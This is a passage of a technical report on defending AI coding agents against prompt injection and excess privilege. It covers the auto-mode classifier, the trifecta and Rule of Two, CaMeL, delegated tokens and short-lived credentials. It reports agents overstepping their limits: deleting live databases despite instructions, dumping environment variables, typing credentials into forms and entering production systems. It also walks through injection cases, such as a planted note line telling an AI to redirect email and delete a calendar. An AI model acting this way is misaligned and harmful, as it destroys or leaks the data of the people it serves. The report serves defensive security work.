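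Newer results are mostly better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

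besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand report, gives much worse results from a test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which things the agent was allowed to change sat next to similar things it wasn't. Auto mode reportedly failed to block 115 of 142 overreaching actions, or 81%, and blocked about 20% of the acceptable ones. Because the tasks were designed this way, the figures don't contradict Anthropic's, and they fit its finding that the classifier judges consent badly. The classifier seems to give less protection when the user is less clear about what the agent may do.

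Auto mode became the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, so the classifier's errors now affect more people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. When an agent runs unattended, the harness stops it after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, because nobody is available to approve the action. The company's reviewer needs so few tools that fixed rules can govern nearly all of its calls, and a classifier would be most useful as a second check.

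### How acceptable decisions combine into a leak

Permission rules usually apply to one call at a time. In 2026 Meged, an engineer at the security firm Novee, showed how a series of individually acceptable calls can leak a secret. He tested automated agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the vendors' own repositories, in configurations the vendors supply or recommend. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports his findings, based on an interview.

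In the typical case, a pull request contained a believable bug report that included commands. The harness approved the commands because they only read data, and the agent then posted their output in the discussion, which was part of its job. Each decision was defensible alone, but together they published whatever the commands had read. Anthropic's agent leaked secrets this way. Anthropic fixed each route Meged reported, but he kept finding others. The last one needed no connection to an attacker's server, so an egress allowlist wouldn't have blocked it.

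The other two vendors' failures also occurred between steps. Google's harness accepted a restriction from the operator but didn't enforce it when the command ran. In OpenAI's case, one stage of a job could write a file that a later stage treated as trusted instructions. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that all three vendors released mitigations. Google changed which inputs its agent trusts when it runs unattended, and OpenAI now documents the instruction file as untrusted input.

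Meged's remedy is to check data again when the harness uses it. A label such as "read-only" describes what a command does to the machine, not who will see its output. In the pull-request example, running tests and posting comments are both reasonable permissions, but together they can publish a token that a test has printed. The company needs a rule about what data can pass from the tests to the comments, such as removing secrets from the log before the model reads it.

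Some newer systems apply rules to such paths automatically. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) describes SEAgent, which labels each tool, agent and database and records how information moves between them. It uses policies to block an action, allow it or ask for approval, depending on the route the data has taken. For instance, it could let an agent post comments but ask for approval if the agent has just read from a secret store. In the developers' own tests, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. They assume that an agent exceeds its authority only when hostile input prompts it to, but the PocketOS agent deleted a database without any such input.

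### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A company can also check a planned agent for dangerous combinations of abilities before building it. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through prompt injection: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent lacks any one of them, this kind of theft fails, because the attacker has no private data to steal, no way to give the agent instructions, or no way to get the data out. The agent in Noma Security's demonstration had all three: it could read private repositories, it read hostile text in a public issue, and it could post a public comment.

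Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, is similar but has a broader third property. An agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session. If the task needs all three, the agent should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check.

| Willison's trifecta | Meta's Rule of Two | The reviewing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | Processes untrustworthy inputs | Yes: descriptions, changed files and test logs |
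| Access to private data | Can reach sensitive systems or private data | Yes: private code and the token |
| Ability to communicate externally | Can change state or communicate externally | Yes: the open network, comments, and write access in 40 repositories |

The agent as the company first set it up has every property on both lists. It needs untrusted text because its job is to read contributors' work. It also needs private data because the repository is private, although a narrower token would reduce how much it can reach. That leaves external communication, the third property, as the one to restrict. An egress allowlist blocks access to the open network, but the agent can still send data out by posting comments.

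The company could have the agent draft its review and let a maintainer post it. This adds one approval per pull request, but the maintainer wants to read the review anyway, so approval fatigue may be less of a problem than with prompts about shell commands. It would also satisfy Meta's rule, as long as the tests run without the token or any other way to change the company's systems.

Splitting the work into two sessions helps less than it seems to. If one session summarises the pull request and a second acts on the summary, the second still processes untrusted input, because the summary can include injected instructions.

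Neither rule covers every harm. The PocketOS agent could access and delete production data, but it passes both rules because no untrusted text was involved. An agent that reviews public code has no private data to leak, but an injection can still make it recommend a bad change. The rules work best as a quick way to find designs that need more protection, and a design that passes still needs the other controls.

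### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

Some designs let an agent keep all three abilities but prevent untrusted text from controlling how it uses them. In the simplest, plan-then-execute, the model writes a list of actions after reading only the user's request, and the harness carries out only those actions. If the reviewer's plan is to read the description, read the changed files, run the tests, write a review and post it, text in the description can't add another action.

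The injected text can still affect the content of the planned actions. The model writes the review after reading the description, so a hostile description can change the review's contents. A fixed plan also works poorly when something unexpected happens. If the tests fail because a package is missing, the plan has no step for installing it.

Willison's 2023 two-model pattern separates the work further. A privileged model plans and requests tool calls but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model produces a summary, the privileged model can refer to it by name, for instance in an instruction to post it, without reading it.

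Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much protection this separation gives. They used the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection against agents that use tools, which pairs each of 16 user tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, an attack that transfers money fails if the user only wanted a summary of recent payments. In the other 47, the plan already contained every tool call the attacker needed. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for instance, the attacker only has to change the account number.

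### One email through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses these remaining attacks by tracking where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes CaMeL's parts. A privileged model writes its plan as a program in restricted Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted sources. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools, and tags the values. It can check the tags against policies before each tool call.

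Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the notes from Monday's meeting and email the summary to the person the notes list as chair.

1. The privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program with four steps: open the notes, extract the chair's address, summarise the notes, and send the summary to that address.
2. The interpreter opens the notes. It tags the text with its source, a shared file, and with the people who may read it, who are the six people at the meeting.
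3. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address. An attacker has added a line that tells any AI to give the attacker's address as the chair's, and to delete the user's calendar. The model may return the wrong address, but it has no tool for deleting anything, and the program contains no such step.
4. The quarantined model summarises the notes. The interpreter tags both the address and the summary as derived from the notes.
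5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter applies a policy: private data may go only to someone who is allowed to read it. The attacker isn't one of the six, so the interpreter refuses to send.

In a run without an attack, the chair is one of the six and receives the email. In the attack, the two-model pattern alone would have let the email go to the attacker, because the plan was intact and only a value in it had changed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives an email policy of this kind as its example of how CaMeL protects data. The policy doesn't check whether the summary is true, so an attacker who can edit the notes can still mislead the chair.

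The guarantee also depends on complete tracking. Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL's tags that appears when a program changes a value only if a secret meets some condition. If the condition isn't met, the line that changes the value never runs, and the interpreter never marks the value as depending on the secret. But the unchanged value reveals that the condition wasn't met. An attacker could learn secrets piece by piece this way. To close this gap, they built a system with a computer-checked proof that its tracking doesn't have it.

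### Security and completed tasks

Garby and colleagues report that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had written the document. CaMeL's developers don't claim that it stops this kind of attack. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in completed tasks in that evaluation as comparatively modest.

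A rerun in 2026 found a larger drop in completed tasks. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies switched on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 task runs with each of two models, about half as many as without the policies. TypeGuard, a newer system that enforces similar policies, fell from 15 of 21 tasks to 8 on workplace-messaging tasks, where CaMeL completed 7. Some of these tasks require data flows that a strict policy forbids, such as paying a bill from a file that anybody could have written.

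Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, can declare in its plan that it accepts an untrusted value for a particular action. This exception stays visible to reviewers in the program. Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file that the attacker had replaced. Tracking where data came from can't help much here, because the user asked the agent to trust the file.

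Systems with several agents need additional protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL separately to three agents: a coordinator, a database reader and a messaging agent. The coordinator never read the text injected into the database, but its request to the messaging agent included a summary that contained that text. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so the agent sent job applicants' details to an outsider. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter keeps values that came from tools out of the instructions.

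| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with policies (Garby and colleagues' rerun) | Banking | None in completed runs | 18 of 48 |
| Randori | Banking | 2 of 1,296 | About twice as many as CaMeL with policies |
| CaMeL around each agent, no policies | Several agents, five models | 0.2%, compared with 12.9% unprotected | 21.6 percentage points fewer than unprotected |
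| Multi-CaMeL, no policies | Several agents, five models | 0.0% | A further 3.2 points fewer |

In the last two rows, the attack rates come from one benchmark and the completed tasks from another, AssetOpsBench, which tests professional tasks that several agents share. For the two strongest models, putting CaMeL around each agent lowered task completion by 13.4 points instead of 21.6, so better planners seem to lose less performance. However, these tests ran without data policies, and Garby and colleagues' results suggest that policies cause much of the loss.

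Results varied widely between models around the 12.9% average. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the unprotected GPT-4.1 and never against the unprotected GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had nothing left to prevent for GPT-5.5 on this benchmark. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show immunity to an attacker who adapts. The main argument for using these designs with strong models is that their protection doesn't depend on the model's resistance, which benchmarks of this kind can't show.

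*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's code before any of it runs. The model writes each action as a piece of program code, and a compiler rejects the whole piece if it uses a function that the surrounding program hasn't made available. If the only function for reaching GitHub is one that comments on the current pull request, code that tries to delete a branch never runs. The system solved 76.0% of 392 tasks on a customer-service benchmark, about the same as an ordinary agent. This result measures usefulness, not how well the system resists attack.

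### Use in mainstream products

The results for CaMeL and its successors come from research software tested on benchmarks, but at least one widely used product contains part of the two-model pattern. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code fetches a web page, a separate model call usually reads the page and the main model receives that call's answer instead of the raw text. An injection on the page is therefore less likely to reach the main model. However, the answer still enters the main model's context as ordinary text, and the main model continues to choose actions after reading it, whereas CaMeL's privileged model would never see the answer.

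Like a privileged model, auto mode's classifier doesn't see tool results. But it can only block calls proposed by the main model, which has read everything, including those results.

A fixed plan would suit the company's reviewer better than it would suit most coding agents, because the reviewer performs the same few steps for every pull request. A quarantined model could write the review, and the harness could post it to a destination that no contributor's text can change. An agent that repairs bugs is harder to confine this way, because it often chooses its next action based on an error message it has just read, and a plan written beforehand cannot anticipate every error.

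## Over-privileged identity and least privilege

Permission rules in the harness apply only to calls that pass through the harness. A test that reads the GitHub token can call GitHub directly, and so can someone who steals the token and uses it a month later. A limit that has to hold in these cases too belongs in the credential, which GitHub checks on every request.

### Counting the excess

Excess privilege is the set of permissions an agent has but doesn't need for its task. In the pull-request example, each permission pairs one repository with one action, and 118 of the token's 120 permissions are excess.

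The company could narrow the token in two ways, and they differ greatly in effect.

| Token | Pairs granted | Pairs in excess |
|---|---|---|
| 40 repositories; read code, write code, comment | 120 | 118 |
| 40 repositories; read code, comment | 80 | 78 |
| One repository; read code, write code, comment | 3 | 1 |
| One repository; read code, comment | 2 | 0 |

Restricting the token to one repository removes 117 of the 118 excess pairs. The remaining pair is permission to change the code under review, which could do more damage than permission to comment in the other 39 repositories. Counting excess pairs is a quick way to find a token with far too much access, but the company still has to consider what an attacker could do with each remaining pair.

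The number of excess pairs also depends on which program uses the token. The harness needs both pairs to fetch the code and post the comment. The contributor's tests need neither, so all 120 pairs are excess for a test that can read the token.

Agents tend to accumulate permissions they don't need, because a missing permission produces an error message and somebody adds it the same day, while an unneeded one produces no message. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the everyday examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings instead of only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

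### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building with it. He had told the agent to make no further changes. Replit then announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The agent needed a database to experiment on, but not permission to delete the live one. With separate databases and separate credentials, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data.

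The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 followed a similar course, except that the agent used a token it had found on the user's machine. A list of the permissions deliberately given to the agent would have looked reasonable, so an operator measuring excess privilege has to count every credential the agent can reach. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any more, and use them to gain further access.

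Access to backups should be limited too. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who advise companies to keep unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't access. The agent still has excess privileges, but if it deletes data, the company can restore it and suffers an outage rather than a permanent loss.

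Excess privilege can also expose data without destroying it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security vendor NordLayer says it observed at a company. A quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes, much like the agent in the example. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a file containing the GitLab token it needed. The same file held production passwords, a token for the internal human-resources system, and credentials for a business-intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI provider.

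The assistant then worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. Instead of stopping, it printed every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords. It recognised its mistake and recommended replacing the credentials. NordLayer has a commercial interest, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone misused the secrets. Still, the exposure began in an ordinary way. The assistant needed one secret, the project stored it in a file with several others, and reading that file was the obvious way to get it.

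The security firm Okta, which also sells identity controls, saw an agent go further. According to SC Media's *Phishing the agent*, Okta's researchers asked an agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business. The agent typed its entire store of credentials, including passwords and a GitHub token, into a visible field, though nobody had asked for them. These single cases don't show how often agents make such mistakes, but they do show that the mistakes don't require an injection.

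### Three arrangements for an agent's identity

The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's login. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually works this way because the programs it starts run under the developer's account. NIST notes that the agent can then impersonate the user and has all of the user's broad access. Sharing a login also makes it hard to prove who did something. *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop commentary on US government systems, points out that the log shows the employee's account but not whether the employee or the agent acted.

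Restrictions on an agent are easy to bypass under this arrangement. In another case from NordLayer, a company's official connection between its AI assistant and its documentation site blocked the assistant from certain pages. An employee asked whether a personal access token would get around the block, and it did. The employee probably wanted convenience. As long as users can create tokens that carry their own permissions and give them to an agent, the agent can bypass limits on the official connection.

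A second arrangement is a shared service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. Suppose the company created its token for the reviewer, then also gave it to an agent that sorts bug reports and a job that publishes releases. The account now needs every permission that any of the three needs, which is one way a token for reading code and posting comments comes to include write access to 40 repositories. Each program added to the account can give the others more permissions they don't need, and the log records all their actions under one name.

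In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity and acts for a user with part of that user's authority.

| | User's login | Shared service account | Own identity with delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can misuse it? | Anyone who can steer the agent or steal the login, with everything the user may do | Anyone who can steer any program on the account, with everything the account may do | Anyone who can steer the agent, within the authority delegated to it |
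| What does the log show? | The user | The account | The agent and the user it acted for |
| How does the company revoke it? | By ending the user's sessions or changing the login, which also interrupts the user | By changing the credential, which stops every program that shares it | By disabling the agent or withdrawing one grant |

Claude Cowork uses a version of the third arrangement. The user's credentials stay on the host, and each session in the virtual machine gets a token with fewer permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's credentials. Anthropic hasn't decided whether an agent that works across many companies' services should have its own identity or extend the user's, but it suspects the answer is a mixture.

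The first two arrangements can be particularly dangerous together. NVIDIA's red team found several agents that held one person's credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. A colleague with no access to a system could ask the agent to use it, and the action would be logged under the credential owner's name. The red team could often also extract the credentials and use them without the agent.

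NVIDIA recommends restricting each agent to a list of named users and matching its permissions to those of its current user. Its red team found agents that ignored unauthorised users much harder to test, though NVIDIA gives no count of the agents or of successful attacks. But this restriction depends on the listed users keeping control of their accounts. Okta's researchers simulated the takeover of a Telegram account that controlled an agent. The agent refused to send a token in the chat, but the researchers manipulated it into posting a screenshot that showed the token.

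Credentials that agents find can be as dangerous as those they are given. SC Media reports that in July 2026, exposed credentials helped OpenAI's evaluation agents get into production systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### Delegation through token exchange

Delegated identity needs a token that names two parties. When a maintainer asks the reviewing agent to look at a pull request, for example, the token should name both the maintainer and the agent. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most buttons that connect an app to someone's account, has an extension for this called Token Exchange, published in 2020.

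1. The harness holds a token that identifies the maintainer. The agent has a separate token that identifies the agent.
2. The harness sends both to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and states what access it wants: to read code and post comments in this repository.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this maintainer. The maintainer's token can carry a field that names who may do so.
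4. The server issues a new token. Its subject is the maintainer, and an "actor" field names the agent.
5. The code-hosting service receives the new token with the agent's request. It can check the permissions of both parties and record both in its log.

The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token has no actor field. The service then treats the request as the maintainer's own, and the log does not show that an agent made it, just as with an inherited login. A company that uses token exchange therefore still needs to check which kind of token its server issues.

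If the reviewing agent hands part of the work to another agent, the actor field can also contain the earlier actor, so the token records the chain. Under the standard, services should base their decision only on the subject and the current actor, and earlier actors are included only for information. A low-privilege agent earlier in the chain therefore doesn't automatically limit what a later one may do. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry authorisation through such chains so that authority shrinks with each handover.

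The operator, not token exchange, determines how much authority the new token should have, by setting a policy in the authorisation server. Traditional OAuth scopes are coarse, and a single scope might cover every repository a user can reach. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, which lets a program ask for particular actions on a particular resource. If the service doesn't support such requests, the narrowest token it offers may still grant too much authority.

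### Why the agent should get the intersection

The most defensible policy is to allow an action only if both the user and the agent have permission for it. Suppose the company extends its code-review agent to all 40 repositories and allows it to read code and post comments in each. The agent then has 80 permissions, counting each action in each repository as one. A maintainer who may read code, write code and comment in six repositories has 18, and a contractor who may read and comment in one has two.

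| Who asks for the review | User's pairs | Agent's pairs | Pairs that both have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | 18 | 80 | 12 |
| Contractor | 2 | 80 | 2 |

If the service checked only the agent's permissions, the contractor could use the agent to read code in 39 repositories that the contractor can't open, making the agent a confused deputy. If the service checked only the user's permissions, an agent whose job is to comment would gain the maintainer's right to change code. Allowing only the intersection of the two sets of permissions prevents both problems. For the maintainer, the intersection still allows 12 pairs, but the review needs only two, so the token should also name the repository.

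Rittenhouse and Johnson apply the same principle to data. If a person can't retrieve a record through the normal application, an agent working for that person shouldn't be able to either. They want the company's existing access system to apply the user's permissions during retrieval, before the results reach the model. Telling the model to withhold certain records is not a substitute for this check.

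In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company without this check gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. Limiting the agent to the intersection of its permissions and the insider's would block the deletion, because the insider has no right to delete the logs.

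The intersection gives much less protection against injected text when the user has broad permissions. If a maintainer asks the agent to review a pull request that contains an injection, the agent is acting for the maintainer, so the attacker can use all 12 pairs without exceeding anyone's permissions.

It also requires the company to decide who the user is. The reviewer in the example starts automatically when somebody opens a pull request, so the user could be either the contributor who opened it or the employee who set up the agent. The contributor is the safer choice, because the agent can then reach only what the contributor already could, whatever the contributor writes. Under that rule, GitHub's agent in Noma Security's demonstration could have read only what the issue's author could read, so it would have had nothing private to leak.

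A nightly job has no user whose permissions can further limit it, so its own permissions must be narrow enough by themselves.

### What the six agencies recommend

The guidance that the six agencies released on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026) favours separate identities. It says each agent should be a distinct principal, meaning a party that systems can recognise and hold to its own permissions, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a registry of approved agents, refuse any agent or key that isn't in it, and regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running.

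The agencies also want a central service to check identity and permission for each request, because an approval given at startup may be out of date by the time an agent uses it. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. If an agent delegates authority without specific approval, the grant should expire after a set time and the system should record the chain of grants. Any extra rights the organisation grants for a subtask should end when the subtask does.

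Most of this guidance would help an investigator work out what happened in an incident, but only some of it reduces excess privilege. A registered agent with its own certificate and 120 pairs is still over-privileged, so the company in the example could follow the advice on keys and registries and still have the main problem. The guidance also includes no test results that an organisation could use to decide which recommendations to adopt first.

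The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Some leading companies already go well beyond that. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. It argues that not using capable agents now means giving up more than it used to, and that organisations should use them but put hard limits on what they can reach. The agencies would rather organisations give agents little access at first and extend it as they gain experience. For a company without Anthropic's security staff, the agencies' position seems more prudent, particularly where a mistake is hard to reverse.

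### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is working on more detailed guidance through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstrations with commercially available products. In February 2026, NCCoE published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments until 2 April. Its questions include whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, how organisations should issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how to record that an agent is acting on someone's behalf.

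The August post summarises the bad habits the project aims to correct, such as shared credentials and overly broad access. It argues that companies can already solve much of the problem with existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE (which gives each running program a verifiable identity). The problem is harder for consumer services, because a shop may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password.

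After the concept paper drew more than 600 responses, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for records that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

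Biometric Update says the final product will be a practice guide with example systems and build details. But in November 2026 the project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described a "potential" project and asked for comments on its scope and feasibility. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) FedScoop reports that in September the centre outlined a demonstration for software development and operations, which would be close to the pull-request example. For now, a company can use the principles as a checklist, but it has no tested design from NIST to copy.

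### Can anyone know in advance what an agent will need?

Least privilege assumes that somebody can list the permissions a task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents undermine this assumption. The developer of an ordinary phone app writes it for a fixed purpose, declares the permissions it needs, and can expect others to check the code against that list. An agent has no such fixed purpose or code. The permissions it needs depend on how the user describes the task, often vaguely and in a single sentence.

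The permissions an agent needs may change during a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise one GitLab issue, and the agent finds that it depends on another. A good summary covers both, so the agent now needs access to an issue the user didn't mention. But the reason for the extra access comes from text the agent has just read, which an attacker may have written. If the system widens permissions whenever the text seems to justify it, an attacker can use that text to gain access.

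The objection is a good reason not to promise an exact fit for a general assistant, but it is a weak defence of the token in the example. Reviewing one repository doesn't require write access to 39 others, so the token can be reduced from 120 pairs to three by checking which repository the agent works in, without predicting its behaviour. Only the last few permissions are uncertain, and how uncertain they are depends on the job. The reviewing agent does the same thing each time, while an agent that repairs bugs may need a different service every day.

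The most straightforward control is **per-task grants**, where the system issues permissions when a task starts and withdraws them when it ends. For the reviewer, the event that starts the task already includes the repository's name, so ordinary software can choose the two pairs without consulting a model. An agent that needs more permissions can request them, but someone has to answer. NIST warns that these requests cause the same approval fatigue as other permission prompts, so per-task grants work best when extra requests are rare.

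**Inferring permissions from the request** suits less predictable work. A model reads the user's request and proposes a policy, and ordinary software enforces it. If the model does this before the agent reads anything else, outside text can't influence the policy. But the policy can't cover the second GitLab issue, because the agent hasn't discovered it yet.

A follow-up request raises a similar problem, because the agent's context may already contain hostile text. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the context and inferring a new policy. They judge this secure but wasteful, since the agent loses what it has learned. The open research problems they list include predicting policies from natural-language tasks and developing formal languages that would let software check how a new policy changes an agent's overall privileges.

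**Trimming by observed use** takes the opposite approach. The company records which permissions the agent uses for some weeks and removes the rest. This needs no predictions and would quickly expose the unused right to write code. It has some less obvious weaknesses:

- It finds what the agent needs over the whole period, which can be far more than it needs at once. If the reviewer works in all 40 repositories during a month, trimming leaves 80 pairs, although each review needs two.
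- It can remove permissions that the agent needs only rarely. If one review in 100 needs some extra permission, there is a 37% chance that 100 reviews will pass without using it (0.99¹⁰⁰). The next review that needs it will fail.
- The agent has its full permissions throughout the observation period, and an attack during that period may make a harmful action look normal.

Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the rules that detect unusual behaviour, starting with the riskiest agents. Help Net Security points out that these agents would then run for a month under untuned rules. Starting with few permissions and adding more when a refused request proves justified avoids this exposure. It causes more interruptions early on, but the errors are visible, and the result is a delayed review rather than a lost database.

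Few measurements show how many tasks fail under narrow, temporary permissions or how much damage those permissions prevent. The agencies and NIST recommend them without reporting either figure, and Christodorescu and colleagues offer research questions instead of results. The closest figure comes from Garby and colleagues' rerun of CaMeL, in which switching on the policies roughly halved the number of completed tasks. Those policies restrict the flow of data between tools, so the figure doesn't estimate the effect of narrower credentials, but it does suggest that a strict policy can prevent many tasks from being completed when the work is varied.

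A company can get a better estimate for its own agent by replaying a few hundred past reviews in a test copy of its repositories, using a token with only the two pairs, and counting the refusals. Each refusal means that either the company overlooked a permission the agent needs or the agent attempted an unnecessary step.

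## Short-lived credentials and keeping secrets away from the agent

A company can separately change what a credential permits, how long it works, and who holds it. Limiting the reviewing agent's token to one repository changes only what it permits. A contributor's test could still copy the token and use it from another computer for the rest of its 90 days. A shorter lifetime would reduce that period, and keeping the token out of the tests' environment would prevent the copying.

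### How a program gets a one-hour token

GitHub issues short-lived tokens to GitHub Apps, which are software identities that an organisation registers and installs on chosen repositories. Suppose the company registers its reviewer as an app and runs a small token service on a machine that runs no agents or tests.

1. The token service holds the app's private key. When somebody opens a pull request, the service signs a statement that names the app, and GitHub checks the signature. The statement is valid for at most ten minutes.
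2. The token service asks for permission to read code and comment on pull requests in one repository. GitHub returns a token with those permissions.
3. The harness uses the token to fetch the code and post the review. The token works only at GitHub.
4. GitHub stops accepting the token after one hour, or sooner if the harness asks GitHub to revoke it.

The token is still slightly broader than the review needs, because GitHub's permission to comment on pull requests also covers editing and closing them.

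The private key in step 1 has no expiry date, and anyone who steals it can keep requesting new tokens. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intrusion, disclosed by Microsoft in November, that began with a secret of this type. An attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found the secret that an application used to prove its identity, and signed in to Microsoft's identity service as that application. Five minutes after starting its search, it was taking data from the victim's key store. Shorter-lived tokens would have done little to stop this, because the attacker could use the secret to request new ones.

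Some programs can prove their identity without a stored secret. When a job runs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automatic test pipelines, GitHub can give it a signed statement naming the repository, the branch and the workflow. AWS can check the signature and, if the company has configured it to trust that repository, return temporary credentials. These last one hour by default, and the company can set the duration to between 15 minutes and 12 hours. But because the statement identifies the job as a whole, a malicious test running inside the job may be able to request credentials in the same way.

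### Expiry and revocation

Revocation depends on somebody noticing a leak and acting on it, and people often delete the leaked secret without revoking it. The security firm Flare searched Docker Hub, a public library of container images, and found exposed keys in more than 10,000 images uploaded in one month of 2025. IBTimes UK's *Docker Hub Images Leak Auth Keys* reports that about a quarter of the developers responsible removed the secret from the image, but in about three-quarters of those cases they didn't revoke the key, so any earlier copy still worked. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

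Installing a security update doesn't cancel stolen keys either. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* describes a campaign in November 2026 in which one attacker took over 50,000 secrets from at least 19,000 machines through a flaw for which a fix had been available for a year. A company that installs the fix after such an attack still has to replace every secret the machine could reach. A short-lived token stops working when it expires, even if nobody has noticed the theft.

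Expiry also matters because revoking a token doesn't always take effect immediately. It does if the service looks up each token in the issuer's records. But some tokens are self-contained. They include their permissions and expiry time, signed by the issuer, so the service can check them without contacting the issuer. Unless the service also checks a list of revoked tokens, it will keep accepting a stolen token after revocation until the token expires, which is at most an hour for a one-hour token.

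### What a shorter lifetime changes

A token stolen at a random moment has half its lifetime left on average. That is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token, a reduction by a factor of 2,160.

If the reviewer's harness gets a new one-hour token for each ten-minute review, a test can steal it only during the review, when the token still has at least 50 minutes left. Revoking the token when the review ends cuts the time a thief can use it to ten minutes at most.

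| Token | Average time left after the theft | Chance that at least ten seconds are left |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, stolen at a random moment | 45 days | 99.9999% |
| One hour, stolen at a random moment | 30 minutes | 99.7% |
| One hour, stolen during a ten-minute review | 55 minutes | 100% |
| The same, revoked when the review ends | 5 minutes | 98.3% |

The last column barely changes, because ten seconds is short compared with any of these lifetimes. Ten seconds is enough to do serious damage, since deleting PocketOS's database took nine, according to the OECD. A malicious test can act as soon as it starts, so even the 1.7% of cases in which the token expires too soon offer no real protection. Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do later but have almost no effect on misuse during the session.

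Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment that shows both effects. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images with decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic, and recorded who used them. In the first round, they uploaded 100 images to Docker Hub. Bots used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute, 93% within five minutes, and all within 15 minutes. The fastest took 7.86 seconds.

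Based on those percentages, the average delay before first use was at most 3.7 minutes. So if a one-hour token leaked in the same way at a random moment in its life, there would be at least a 94% chance that a bot would use it before it expired.

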